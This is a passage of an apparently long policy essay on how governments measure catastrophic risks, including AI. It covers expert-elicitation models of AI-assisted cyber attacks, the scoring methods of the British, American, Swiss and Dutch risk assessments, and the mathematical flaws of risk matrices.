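RAND has also run a Delphi study about AI catastrophes, but its subject was how to prevent them. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts in AI technology and policy rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. They rated how desirable and how feasible each would be as a way to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

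They were not enthusiastic about most of the measures and became more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

RAND published these feasibility judgements in March 2026, more than a year after collecting them, and such judgements can quickly become outdated. That June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, so at least one strict measure had proved feasible. The study also can't show how much any measure would lower the risk.

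### Modelling AI misuse in steps

A poll of experts about catastrophe is hard to check because each expert may have imagined a different sequence of events leading to it. Some researchers have therefore returned to Rasmussen's approach of splitting the sequence into steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that tests of AI models measure abilities in isolation, and that a risk model is needed to connect those abilities to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes describing a scenario, estimating the risk without AI, choosing test scores that indicate how much AI could help, asking experts what those scores imply for each step, and combining the answers.

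The most detailed application so far is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model estimates the yearly damage from four quantities:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the total rises to about $10 million, because 1.5⁴ is roughly 5. Errors also multiply, so if each quantity could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

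Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious software. They asked a panel for the chance that each stage succeeds *given* that the previous one has, which reduces the error from treating the stages as independent. They linked the answers to scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. When a new AI model does better on the tests, an analyst can use the estimate for the higher score without convening a new panel.

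Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. They agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tests got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting estimate without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the starting estimate. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

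The models need thousands of estimates, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the increase in total risk that the human experts predicted could be more than ten times the simulated one.

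In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated damage. An AI able to complete every test would increase it much more. AI raised the number of attacks in some scenarios and their success rate or cost in others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. The nine scenarios are only a sample of cyber attacks, and the models do not cover an AI system that causes harm without a human attacker.

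### Whether to publish the number

The best argument for publishing such estimates is that officials make them anyway. A minister who lets a company release a powerful AI model has assumed that the risk is small enough, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly argues that assumptions are unavoidable in AI policy, so people should state them clearly enough to test and revise. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Lewis's group could find fault with the control rod calculation only because Rasmussen's team had published it.

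The opposing argument is that people remember the number and forget the range. This happened with the Reactor Safety Study, when politicians and the public read the executive summary far more than the calculations. A precise figure can make readers think there is more evidence than there is, and if the figure is low, they may stop discussing the risk too soon. Willis and colleagues had this kind of concern when they chose not to centre their 2024 assessment on probabilities.

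Each argument is right about some estimates. An estimate for one step, such as the chance that a criminal with AI help can get into a company's network, is worth publishing even if the range is wide, because experiments and real attacks can correct it. There is no similar way to check a poll of experts about catastrophe by 2100, so it is weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is, though it is good evidence of what experts believe and how much they disagree.

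The risk of misreading a poll result is greatest when someone copies it into a scoring system designed for floods. On the British likelihood scale, the highest risk in the Delphi study would score 4 out of 5. The panel's estimate of 0.08% for 2030, which assumes slow AI progress, would score 1. An official could cite either as expert opinion on an AI catastrophe, and a minister who saw only the score would not know that one refers to losses of $100 billion and the other to 800 million deaths.

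## Measuring consequences

A long power cut can kill patients, close factories and weaken people's trust in their government. To compare it with a flood or a terrorist attack, assessors have to decide which of these harms to count, how to grade each one, and whether to add them up. These decisions all involve judgements about what matters. British officials convert the harms into a score from 1 to 5, and Swiss officials give them a monetary value. In the American assessment, Willis and colleagues describe each kind of harm separately.

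### The British score

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials assess impact in seven dimensions:

- human welfare: deaths, injuries, physical and mental illness, evacuation and shelter;
- behaviour: changes in what people do, and public outrage;
- essential services: transport, health care, education, finance, food, water, energy, emergency services, telecommunications and government services;
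- the economy: financial damage, including lost working hours;
- the environment: damage such as contamination;
- security: effects on the police, armed forces, borders and courts;
- international order: harm to foreign relations, development work and international law, and displacement of people abroad.

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, based on how widespread, severe and long-lasting the harm is. Most dimensions have several indicators. An earlier internal guide, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a process in which departments fill in a spreadsheet. A Cabinet Office unit then converts the answers into scores and challenges any that look wrong.

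The government publishes only some of the thresholds. The thresholds for deaths, casualties and cost are the same in the 2025 register as in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), including a small overlap between the first two casualty bands. The Royal Academy of Engineering reprinted other thresholds, including those for electricity, from the 2020 edition.

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost | Loss of electricity (2020) |
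|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | 10,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | 100,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | 300,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | 1 million people for over 18 hours |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions | The whole country for any time, or a region for over a week |

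The thresholds imply a price for a life, and that price rises with the score. Level 1 ends at 8 deaths or about £10 million, which is £1.25 million per death. Level 4 ends at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. The price rises because the death thresholds increase fivefold with each level and the cost thresholds tenfold. This is probably a side effect of using round numbers, but it means that economic damage counts for less, relative to deaths, in the largest disasters.

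### How seven scores become one

The 2023 and 2025 registers say only that officials "combine" the seven scores. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition says the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions. It gives no formula, but the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose one disaster kills 1,200 people and does little other harm, so it scores 5 for human welfare and 0 in the other six dimensions. Another scores 3 in all seven. The first disaster ranks as worse if officials use the highest score (5 to 3), but the second does if they take a plain average (3 to 0.7).

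A change in the 2026 register suggests that officials do not simply average the scores for the seven dimensions of impact. They raised the impact score for the failure of water infrastructure from 1 in 2025 to 5, because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. Raising one dimension from 0 to 5 would add only 0.7 to an average of seven. Losing water would also cause deaths and economic damage, but an average near 5 would require almost the highest score in every dimension, including international order. A major outbreak of foot and mouth disease scores 4 although the disease hardly ever infects people, which also suggests that one or two dimensions can decide the overall score.

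Scoring a disaster by its worst harm prevents zeros for other kinds of harm from diluting a severe one. But readers can't tell a disaster that is terrible in one respect from one that is terrible in all of them.

It also makes scores easy to misread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains the "moderate" rating of a cyber attack on data centres as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Those are the thresholds for a score of 3, but an attack could reach that score through cost alone, without causing any deaths. The 2020 register warned readers not to treat its indicators as a list of criteria that an event had to meet.

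Officials also collect evidence about harm to vulnerable groups, but they record it in words and don't include it in the seven scores. They mainly score harm within the UK, even when the disaster happens abroad.

### The American categories

Willis and colleagues use four categories of consequence and do not combine them into a total.

| Category | Levels |
|---|---|
| Mortality (deaths within a few years) | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
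| Ecosystem instability | Less than significant damage; significant damage; a shift to a fundamentally different ecosystem; destruction |
| Societal instability | Economic losses and failures of government, with no defined levels |
| Reduced human capability | Less than significant loss; significant loss; complete loss |

For every category except mortality, they also consider geographic extent (regional or less, continental, hemispheric, or global) and duration (years or less, decades, or centuries or more).

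"Human capability" comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and covers what people are able to do and be. Willis and colleagues emphasise bodily health, relationships and control over one's surroundings. They admit this category is the hardest to define, and they define it loosely so that people with different ideas of a good life can use it.

Governments measure more than deaths because a disaster could bring civil society to a halt while killing far fewer people than extinction would. Assessors who counted only deaths would miss such a disaster, and might also miss ways to prevent it. The wider categories also reflect research showing that people judging risks care about damaged ecosystems and disrupted government as well as deaths.

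A paper submitted to the United Nations disaster office used a simpler definition of a global catastrophe: at least 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million, so a death count alone does not capture what people usually mean by a catastrophe. The paper's definition also seems to leave out gradual harm and the breakdown of governments. The categories that Willis and colleagues use avoid these problems but are less precise. They don't define levels of societal instability, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a failing government and still describe the severity of the situation differently.

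### Where each scale stops

The highest British class for deaths starts at 1,001, while the lowest American class includes everything up to millions, so all the British thresholds fall within that one American class. The British pandemic scenario, with about 840,000 deaths, would also fall within it. On the British scale, that scenario gets the same impact score as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

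If officials extended their scale, with each threshold five times the last, the pandemic would be at level 9, the death of everyone in the UK at level 11, and human extinction at level 14. All three score 5 on the existing scale, so a national register cannot show how much worse extinction would be than the pandemic.

This does little harm to emergency planning, because a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths already requires a full national response and hospitals cannot plan for extinction. It matters more when ministers use the scores to divide money between preventing one disaster and preventing another that could be a thousand times worse. The American classes, by contrast, would be of little use to a local planner, because they would put a train crash and a pandemic with a million deaths in the same class.

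Adding levels would not settle which catastrophes civilization could recover from. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that people can recover from events less severe than a catastrophe, and that extinction is permanent. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how societies recover from catastrophes, because history offers some examples, but low confidence in their understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction. An assessor may therefore be unable to tell whether a risk is existential even from a death toll in the hundreds of millions.

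### The Swiss price list

Some people involved in the 2019 British assessment told the Royal Academy of Engineering that the process was like "comparing apples and oranges". Swiss officials deal with this problem by converting all damage into Swiss francs. Under the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), experts estimate 12 kinds of damage to people, the environment, the economy and society, and officials multiply each estimate by a fixed value.

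| Harm | Value in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One serious injury or illness | 50,000 |
| One minor injury or illness | 1,500 |
| One person needing evacuation, shelter or other help for a day | 250 |
| One person without an essential good or service for a day | 500 |
| One person affected by public disorder for a day | 500 |
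| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem for a year | 330,000 |

Experts count destroyed property, response costs and lost economic output at their actual cost. They include only the harm that the disaster adds, so for a heatwave they subtract the dehydration deaths that would have occurred in an ordinary summer.

Four kinds of damage have no natural unit: violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of public confidence in government. Experts place each of these in a severity class using a written description. Officials then assign it the average value of property damage in the same class.

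The Federal Office for Civil Protection says the values roughly represent what society would pay to avoid one more unit of harm. The value assigned to a death comes from a study of what people would pay to reduce accident and health risks. If people would pay 74 francs on average to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, this implies a value of 74 × 100,000, or 7.4 million francs, per death.

Officials can add up different kinds of harm by expressing them in a common unit. If a disaster kills 100 people and leaves a million without an essential service for three days, the deaths count as 740 million francs and the lost service as 1.5 billion. One death therefore counts as much as 14,800 people losing an essential service for a day.

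Many people will object to putting a monetary value on deaths, but it is hard to avoid. The British thresholds also equate deaths with money, though implicitly and at a rate that changes with the score. A reader who thinks the Swiss figure of 7.4 million francs per death is too low can change it and recalculate the total.

A more serious objection is that the amount someone would pay to avoid a tiny chance of dying is a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid losing a tenth of its people at once. The method gives the ten-thousandth death the same value as the first, although the survivors of a very large disaster may have no working hospitals or government. The total also depends on values that change for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Officials recently raised the value of a death from 6.2 million to 7.4 million francs, which added 12 billion francs to the assessed cost of a disaster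 that kills 10,000 people.

The prices for harms without a unit are also somewhat circular. Experts judge that a loss of confidence in government belongs in, say, the fifth of eight classes, and the method gives it the price of that class. Nobody has measured what the Swiss would pay to keep that confidence, so the franc figure looks like a measurement but adds nothing to the experts' judgement. The prices are also capped at the average value of the highest class, about 85 billion francs, so even a complete and permanent loss of confidence in the government would count for no more than about 11,500 deaths.

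### One failure, scored twice

Suppose most British banks and public bodies use AI agents built on the same model to approve payments and process claims. When the agents start corrupting records, the banks and public bodies switch them off. For three weeks, card payments work only intermittently, wages and benefits arrive late or not at all, and tax offices, courts and councils use paper. The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year, or about £173 billion in three weeks. If the failure reduces output by 7% over those three weeks, it costs about £12 billion.

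The British scores might look like this:

| Dimension | Effects (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 30 deaths and 70 casualties, mostly from missed care | 2 |
| Behaviour | Millions of people feel more vulnerable | 4 |
| Essential services | Most people have no reliable payments or public administration for three weeks | 4 or 5 |
| Economy | £12 billion in lost output | 5 |
| Environment | No damage | 0 |
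| Security | Court hearings and border checks are delayed | 2 |
| International order | Some payments to other countries are late | 1 |

The failure scores 5 if the worst harm determines the result, about 2.6 if all the scores are averaged equally, and 2 if only the number of deaths counts. The published thresholds directly support only the scores for human welfare, behaviour and the economy. Finance and government services count as essential services, and after COVID-19 officials added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services, but the thresholds for these are not public. I therefore chose the essential services score by analogy with health care, where the 2020 register gave a 5 if 40% of the population had no care for 30 days.

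 The scores here are therefore illustrative, and a department with the full thresholds might reach a different one.

The UK government's scenario for a "digital resilience failure" is similar. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would affect financial systems, emergency services and border control, with an impact from moderate to catastrophic. It scores 4 on the government's 2026 matrix, so a score of 5 is plausible for a severe version lasting three weeks.

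The same failure looks much smaller under the American categories. Mortality is in the lowest class and the ecosystem is unharmed. Societal instability is serious, but it is in the lowest classes for extent and duration because it affects one country for less than a year. People lose some control over their lives while they can't reach their money, but only for weeks. Willis and colleagues would almost certainly not call this a global catastrophe.

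Now suppose the failure is worldwide and lasts three years, many governments can no longer collect taxes or pay their staff, and two million people die. The British score stays at 5, the maximum. The American mortality class is also unchanged, and three years still falls in the shortest duration class. But the instability is now global and far more intense. Willis and colleagues describe the collapse of civilization as a fairly rapid social and political breakdown, usually with many deaths, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. The larger failure might fit that description, and their categories reflect this only because they cover more than deaths.

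### Harms that are hard to score

Both versions of the failure noticeably disrupt services, but AI could also cause harm without disrupting any. If a government gradually let AI systems decide who receives benefits, whom the police investigate and which hospitals close, the services might run faster and more cheaply. The British indicators for essential services would all be at 0, even if officials could no longer explain or overturn the decisions.

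Concentration of power is hard to score for a similar reason. A company or small group that controlled the most capable AI systems could gain great influence over a country without killing anyone or damaging the economy. Assessors would also disagree about when that influence became harmful, because some people would benefit from it and others might approve.

The American categories come closer, because human capability includes control over one's surroundings and societal instability includes failures of government. Willis and colleagues also count slow harms, such as AI spreading through critical infrastructure until civilization collapses. Their longest duration, centuries or more, is useful for harms that people can't reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they cite, includes a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime among existential risks, although the American law would not. But no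 measurable threshold separates a "less than significant" loss of capability from a "significant" one.

The earlier British guide, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, partly solved this problem by telling departments to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a stated period. For AI, a department might describe a five-year fall from 80% to 20% in the share of benefit decisions that a person reviews. Assessors would then have a specific change to judge, though they would still have to decide how harmful it was.

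Officials now assess chronic risks separately, but at each update of the register departments must show how chronic risks such as AI make acute emergencies worse. Slow changes therefore count towards the scores only when they contribute to an emergency, and a loss of control that never led to an emergency would still have no score.

### Counting the benefits

The British guide also says that the assessment does not consider opportunities, and the Swiss method counts only damage. Willis and colleagues use net risk because they think decisions about AI should also consider its benefits. They also apply net risk to pandemics and climate change, because biotechnology and measures such as removing carbon from the air can reduce those dangers.

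Suppose that an AI system used in hospitals saves 500 lives a year, but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that kills 5,000 people. Such failures would kill an average of 100 people a year, so the system would save 400 lives a year on balance. That is a reason to use it, but a more cautious version might be better. If that version saved 470 lives a year and halved the chance of failure, it would save 420 on balance. The useful comparison is therefore with the best alternative, which is seldom to have no such technology at all.

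Net risk can also hide who gains and who loses, and an average is a poor guide if the failure would be irreversible. Assessors should therefore report the benefits, the safeguards and the remaining harm separately, and combine them only if the decision requires it. A regulator deciding whether to approve the hospital system needs the net figure, but an emergency planner needs to plan for the 5,000 deaths, because the lives saved in other years do not reduce the number of ambulances needed on the day the system fails.

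### Counting people who are not yet born

The largest disagreement about consequences is over whether to count future generations. Willis and colleagues' mortality classes count only deaths within a few years, so they leave out people who would never be born because of a catastrophe. This omission makes little difference for most disasters but an enormous one for extinction.

About 8 billion people are alive today, and Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 80 trillion more could live in the future. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million survivors, who might eventually rebuild. Extinction would cause only about 1% more deaths among people alive today, but it could be thousands of times worse if future people count equally, because they would never be born.

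Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, often conclude that preventing human extinction should come before almost everything else, even when extinction is very unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that preventing it should be a dominant consideration for anyone with an impersonal concern for humanity. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this view creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics say that focusing on extinction diverts attention from people already suffering, including those harmed by today's AI through unfair decisions or lost privacy.

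Some alternatives to utilitarianism give more weight to justice, or to special duties to family and community. People who hold these views may put preventing likely harms to vulnerable people now ahead of preventing unlikely harms to everyone later. Critics reply that this is too partial to the present, and that policies are harder to rank without calculating their expected benefits.

Willis and colleagues looked for an approach that people holding either of these positions could accept, and for measures that help with both present and future disasters, such as making communities more resilient.

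Counting only people alive today can still justify a great deal of prevention. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of them on average, which would be worth up to 59 billion francs at the Swiss value of a death. Counting 80 trillion future people as well would multiply the benefit about 10,000 times and could justify measures that impose severe burdens on people now. Both calculations require evidence that the measure reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, and nobody can yet measure such a small change in the risk from AI.

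## Combining likelihood and consequence to rank risks

Once a scenario has a likelihood and a consequence, officials can combine the two to decide which risks to deal with first. The simplest way is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × harm

Multiplying a 10% chance by 500 deaths gives an expected loss of 50 deaths. This figure is an average over many repetitions, since in any one case the disaster either kills 500 people or doesn't happen. Expected loss puts rare and common disasters on one scale. In public, the British government plots its risks on a risk matrix rather than ranking them by expected loss.

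### Reading the British matrix

These are some of the positions on the 2026 matrix, which the UK Government printed in its guide to the register:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 4 (5–25%) | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Water infrastructure failure | 4 (5–25%) | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | 5 (above 25%) | 4 (significant) |
| Digital resilience failure | 4 (5–25%) | 4 (significant) |
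| River flooding | 3 (1–5%) | 4 (significant) |
| Cyber attacks, as a group | 4 (5–25%) | 3 (moderate) |

No catastrophic risk has a likelihood above 25%, so the pandemic and the water failure are as close as any risk on the grid to the corner where likelihood and impact are highest. The BCI calls these two the most severe risks facing the country.

The pandemic and water failure scenarios share a cell for different reasons. The pandemic scenario involves about 840,000 deaths, and given its likelihood, the expected loss is 42,000 to 210,000 deaths over five years. Officials gave water failure its top score mainly because of its effects on essential services. The shared cell shows that both risks are serious, but not that they are equally serious.

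A risk's single position on the matrix can also hide wide uncertainty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts the likelihood of a digital resilience failure at from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact at from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the 25 cells, but the combined matrix shows the risk in only one.

### Cox's criticism

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of these grids and identifies several problems. The most serious is that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It can also give very different risks the same rating, and two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

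*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

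Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are the rarer ones. Take a grid with two levels on each axis, where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and "high" means above 0.5. Suppose that for every risk on the list, the two numbers add up to 0.75:

- Risk A has a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15. One score is high, so the matrix rates it medium. The product is 0.09.
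- Risk B has a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35. Both scores are low, so the matrix rates it low. The product is 0.14.

In every other pair of a medium and a low risk on this list, the risk rated medium is also the smaller one. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk in each pair would always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

This pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The rarer infections were strongly associated with greater severity (correlation −0.81). The matrix put risks that differed a thousandfold in the same "low" category, as Cox would have predicted. But it did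 not reverse the order of any low and medium risks until the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same trend. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

### The same test on the British bands

The UK Government gives an impact score of 3 for 41–200 deaths and 4 for 201–1,000. Consider two disasters whose impact scores depend only on deaths:

| | Chance | Deaths | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Expected deaths |
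|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster A | 6% | 210 | 4, 4 | 12.6 |
| Disaster B | 24% | 190 | 4, 3 | 45.6 |

A ranks above B on the matrix, although B's expected loss is more than three times A's. A's extra 20 deaths put it in a higher impact band, but both risks fall in the same likelihood band even though B is four times as likely.

How bad can these reversals get? Krisper objects to any arithmetic with scores, since they are only labels for ranked classes. The British scales partly escape this objection, because each step on either scale multiplies the quantity by about five. Adding the two scores is therefore a rough substitute for multiplying probability by deaths:

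| Scores (likelihood, impact) | Total | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 0.4–10 |
| 4, 3 | 7 | 2–50 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 10–250 |

The ranges of expected deaths for neighbouring totals overlap, so a risk with a total of 7 can have more expected deaths than one with a total of 8. The ranges for totals of 6 and 8 do not overlap. In the middle of the grid, totals therefore safely show which of two risks has more expected deaths only if they differ by at least two points.

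The matrix is least reliable for the largest disasters because its catastrophic band has no upper limit. A disaster with a 0.2% chance of killing 840,000 people has a total score of 7, while one that is certain to kill 1,000 people has a total score of 9. Yet the first has the higher expected loss, at 1,680 deaths compared with 1,000.

### A planning aid or a budget rule

Defenders of the matrix reply that nobody should use it to divide up money. They say it is a picture that helps people plan and talk about risk, and that small errors in the ranking don't matter much for those purposes.

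The government's descriptions mostly support this reply. The Cabinet Office says the matrix lets users compare risks and informs contingency planning. In a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it reviews the register's scenarios to keep them suitable for emergency preparedness. A hospital that needs a plan for three days without water still needs it if water failure ranks tenth instead of first.

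But the UK Government also invites people to use the matrix for ranking. In the 2026 guide, it says that its standard scales let businesses "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and it lists the most significant risks based on their likelihood and impact. The BCI advises organisations to align their work with these national priorities. It found that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers when they look for new risks. Priorities affect spending even if no official converts a cell of the matrix into a sum of money.

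Even a perfect ranking of risks would not be enough to set a budget, because a spending decision depends on how much each measure would reduce the risk and what it costs. Cox made this point about matrices, and it applies equally to expected loss. Suppose £10 million could either reduce the expected loss from disaster B by a tenth, saving 4.6 lives on average, or halve the expected loss from disaster A, saving 6.3. Spending the money on A would save more lives, even though A is the smaller risk. The matrix is a reasonable way to decide what to discuss first, and it would help if the government printed that advice beside it.

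Krisper would replace matrices entirely with a simulation. Assessors give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of loss. This works well where the ranges have some basis in data, but for a new technology the curve may look much more precise than the guesses behind it.

### Very small chances of enormous harm

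Expected loss does not need bands, but one problem with using it for extreme events is that an average can make a ruinous loss look manageable. The UK Government's *The value of resilience*, a study of cyber attacks on financial firms, describes a mid-sized firm that loses little in many years but has a 1 in 100 chance of a plausible worst case in which it loses more than £230 million. That case adds only about £2.3 million to the firm's average loss, so a firm that set aside only the average would not survive it.

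The opposite problem occurs when a harm is enormous but very unlikely. Suppose someone estimates a one in 100 million chance that a physics experiment will kill everyone alive. With 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 deaths, more than for either disaster in the British example. If the chance is really one in 100 billion, the expected loss is 0.08 deaths, but no evidence could show which probability is correct. And if the assessors think there is just a 1% chance that a third estimate, one in 10,000, is right, the expected loss rises to about 8,000 deaths, so the least credible estimate determines the ranking.

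Philosophers call the view that a large enough harm should outweigh everything else, however small its probability, "fanaticism". There are better arguments for this view than the name suggests.

One argument is about consistency. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 100 lives for a 99% chance of saving 1,000. They would probably accept a slightly lower chance of saving 10,000, and so on. After enough steps, the chance is one in a billion and the number of lives is astronomical. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to say which step was wrong, and accept that at that step a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives saved.

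Another argument is that ignoring small chances gives arbitrary results. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. The old British cut-off of 1 in 20,000 for scenarios worked similarly. But an assessor can divide a disaster with a 1 in 5,000 chance into five versions with a 1 in 25,000 chance each, all of which fall below both cut-offs. Many small chances can also add up to a large one.

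The main argument against fanaticism is that the largest imagined harm takes priority even when there is little evidence for it, because nobody can prove that its probability is low enough to offset its size. Very small probability estimates are also unreliable, because the chance that the analyst made a mistake, as with the control rods in the Reactor Safety Study, is usually much larger than the estimate. With so little evidence, a measure meant to reduce an extreme risk might just as easily increase it.

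These objections are mostly about poor evidence, not small probabilities. It is sensible to multiply the probability of a large asteroid impact by the harm it would do, and to pay for telescopes on that basis, because astronomers can defend their estimate. Nobody can defend the estimate for the physics experiment in the same way. A practical rule would be to rank risks by expected loss only if the order stays the same when the least reliable estimate changes by a factor of ten or a hundred.

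Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are large enough to take seriously, although people sometimes dismiss it as a tiny probability of this kind. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI was 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Spread evenly to 2100, these are equivalent to five-year chances of about 0.03% and 0.19%. The first is close to the geologists' figure for a supereruption. For a British population of 67 million, the expected losses are about 17,000 and 130,000 deaths. The higher figure is within the range for the pandemic scenario, but both risks would get the lowest likelihood score. Unlike the supereruption figure, the AI estimates are not based on a record of past events.

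### When risks are connected

Matrices and lists of expected losses both treat each risk as a separate item. Real risks cause one another, and they share causes.

Adding up probabilities is the most obvious mistake. The correct formula for two events subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A national power cut would also stop the water supply. Suppose such a power cut has a 3% chance, and water failure has a 7% chance from all causes, including power cuts. The chance of at least one of the two is 7%, not 10%, because every such power cut is already counted among the causes of water failure. Adding the expected deaths from each would count some victims twice. Scores are even harder to add. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one.

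AI is particularly hard to represent on a risk matrix because it can affect many entries at once. The same model could help criminals write malicious software, help someone plan a biological attack, and produce convincing false information before an election. Suppose each of these three events has a 2% chance of happening over two years, and a new model doubles each chance to 4%. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one rises from about 6% to about 12%. But the British matrix puts 2% and 4% in the same likelihood band, so it would not show the increase.

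A shared cause also makes it more likely that the attacks happen together. Imagine that nobody knows whether the model will become widely available, and that the chance is 50%. If it does, each attack has a 7% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 1% chance. The average for each attack is still 4%, so its score is the same as before. The chance of all three is different:

- Independent attacks: 0.04³ ≈ 64 in a million
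- Attacks that depend on the model: (0.5 × 0.07³) + (0.5 × 0.01³) ≈ 172 in a million

The second figure is nearly three times the first. The difference matters to emergency services, which might cope with any one of these attacks but not with three in the same month.

The government plots some sensitive risks as a group at their average score, which can also hide the worst of them. The Record noted that in the 2023 register, a cyber attack on the electricity transmission system could be catastrophic, but the government had combined it with all the other cyber attacks. In 2026, the government plotted cyber attacks in the moderate band. Suppose a group contains one attack that would kill 5,000 people and four that would kill 20 each. Their impact scores are 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which average 2.6. That rounds to 3, the score for 41–200 deaths. The true average is 1,016 deaths, which would score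 5. Because each point on the scale stands for a fivefold increase, averaging the scores hides the worst attack much more than averaging the deaths would. Printing each group's highest score next to its average would reveal the danger without identifying the target.

Assessors could produce two sets of scores for all the risks that AI affects, one assuming that a model with a specified ability is widely available and one assuming that it is not. Comparing the two sets would show the total effect of the model's wide availability, which the scores for any single risk cannot show.

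### The Dutch analysis

The Netherlands also weighs likelihood against consequence, but it organises the work by theme and gives it to a network of analysts. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissioned the latest national analysis, which went to parliament on 16 October 2026. The government describes the network as independent in a letter available as 1848.nl's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026). The network for the previous edition, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), included the public health institute, two research organisations, an economics consultancy, the justice ministry's research centre and both intelligence services, so not all the analysts are outside government. Still, they have less reason than a British department to avoid an embarrassing scenario.

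The criteria come from six national interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The analysts judge how badly each scenario would damage these interests. They then assign its overall impact to one of five classes, do the same for its likelihood, and plot the scenarios on a diagram. This method resembles the British matrix and has the weaknesses Cox described. The main difference is that political stability is a separate interest, so a scenario can score highly without many deaths or much economic damage.

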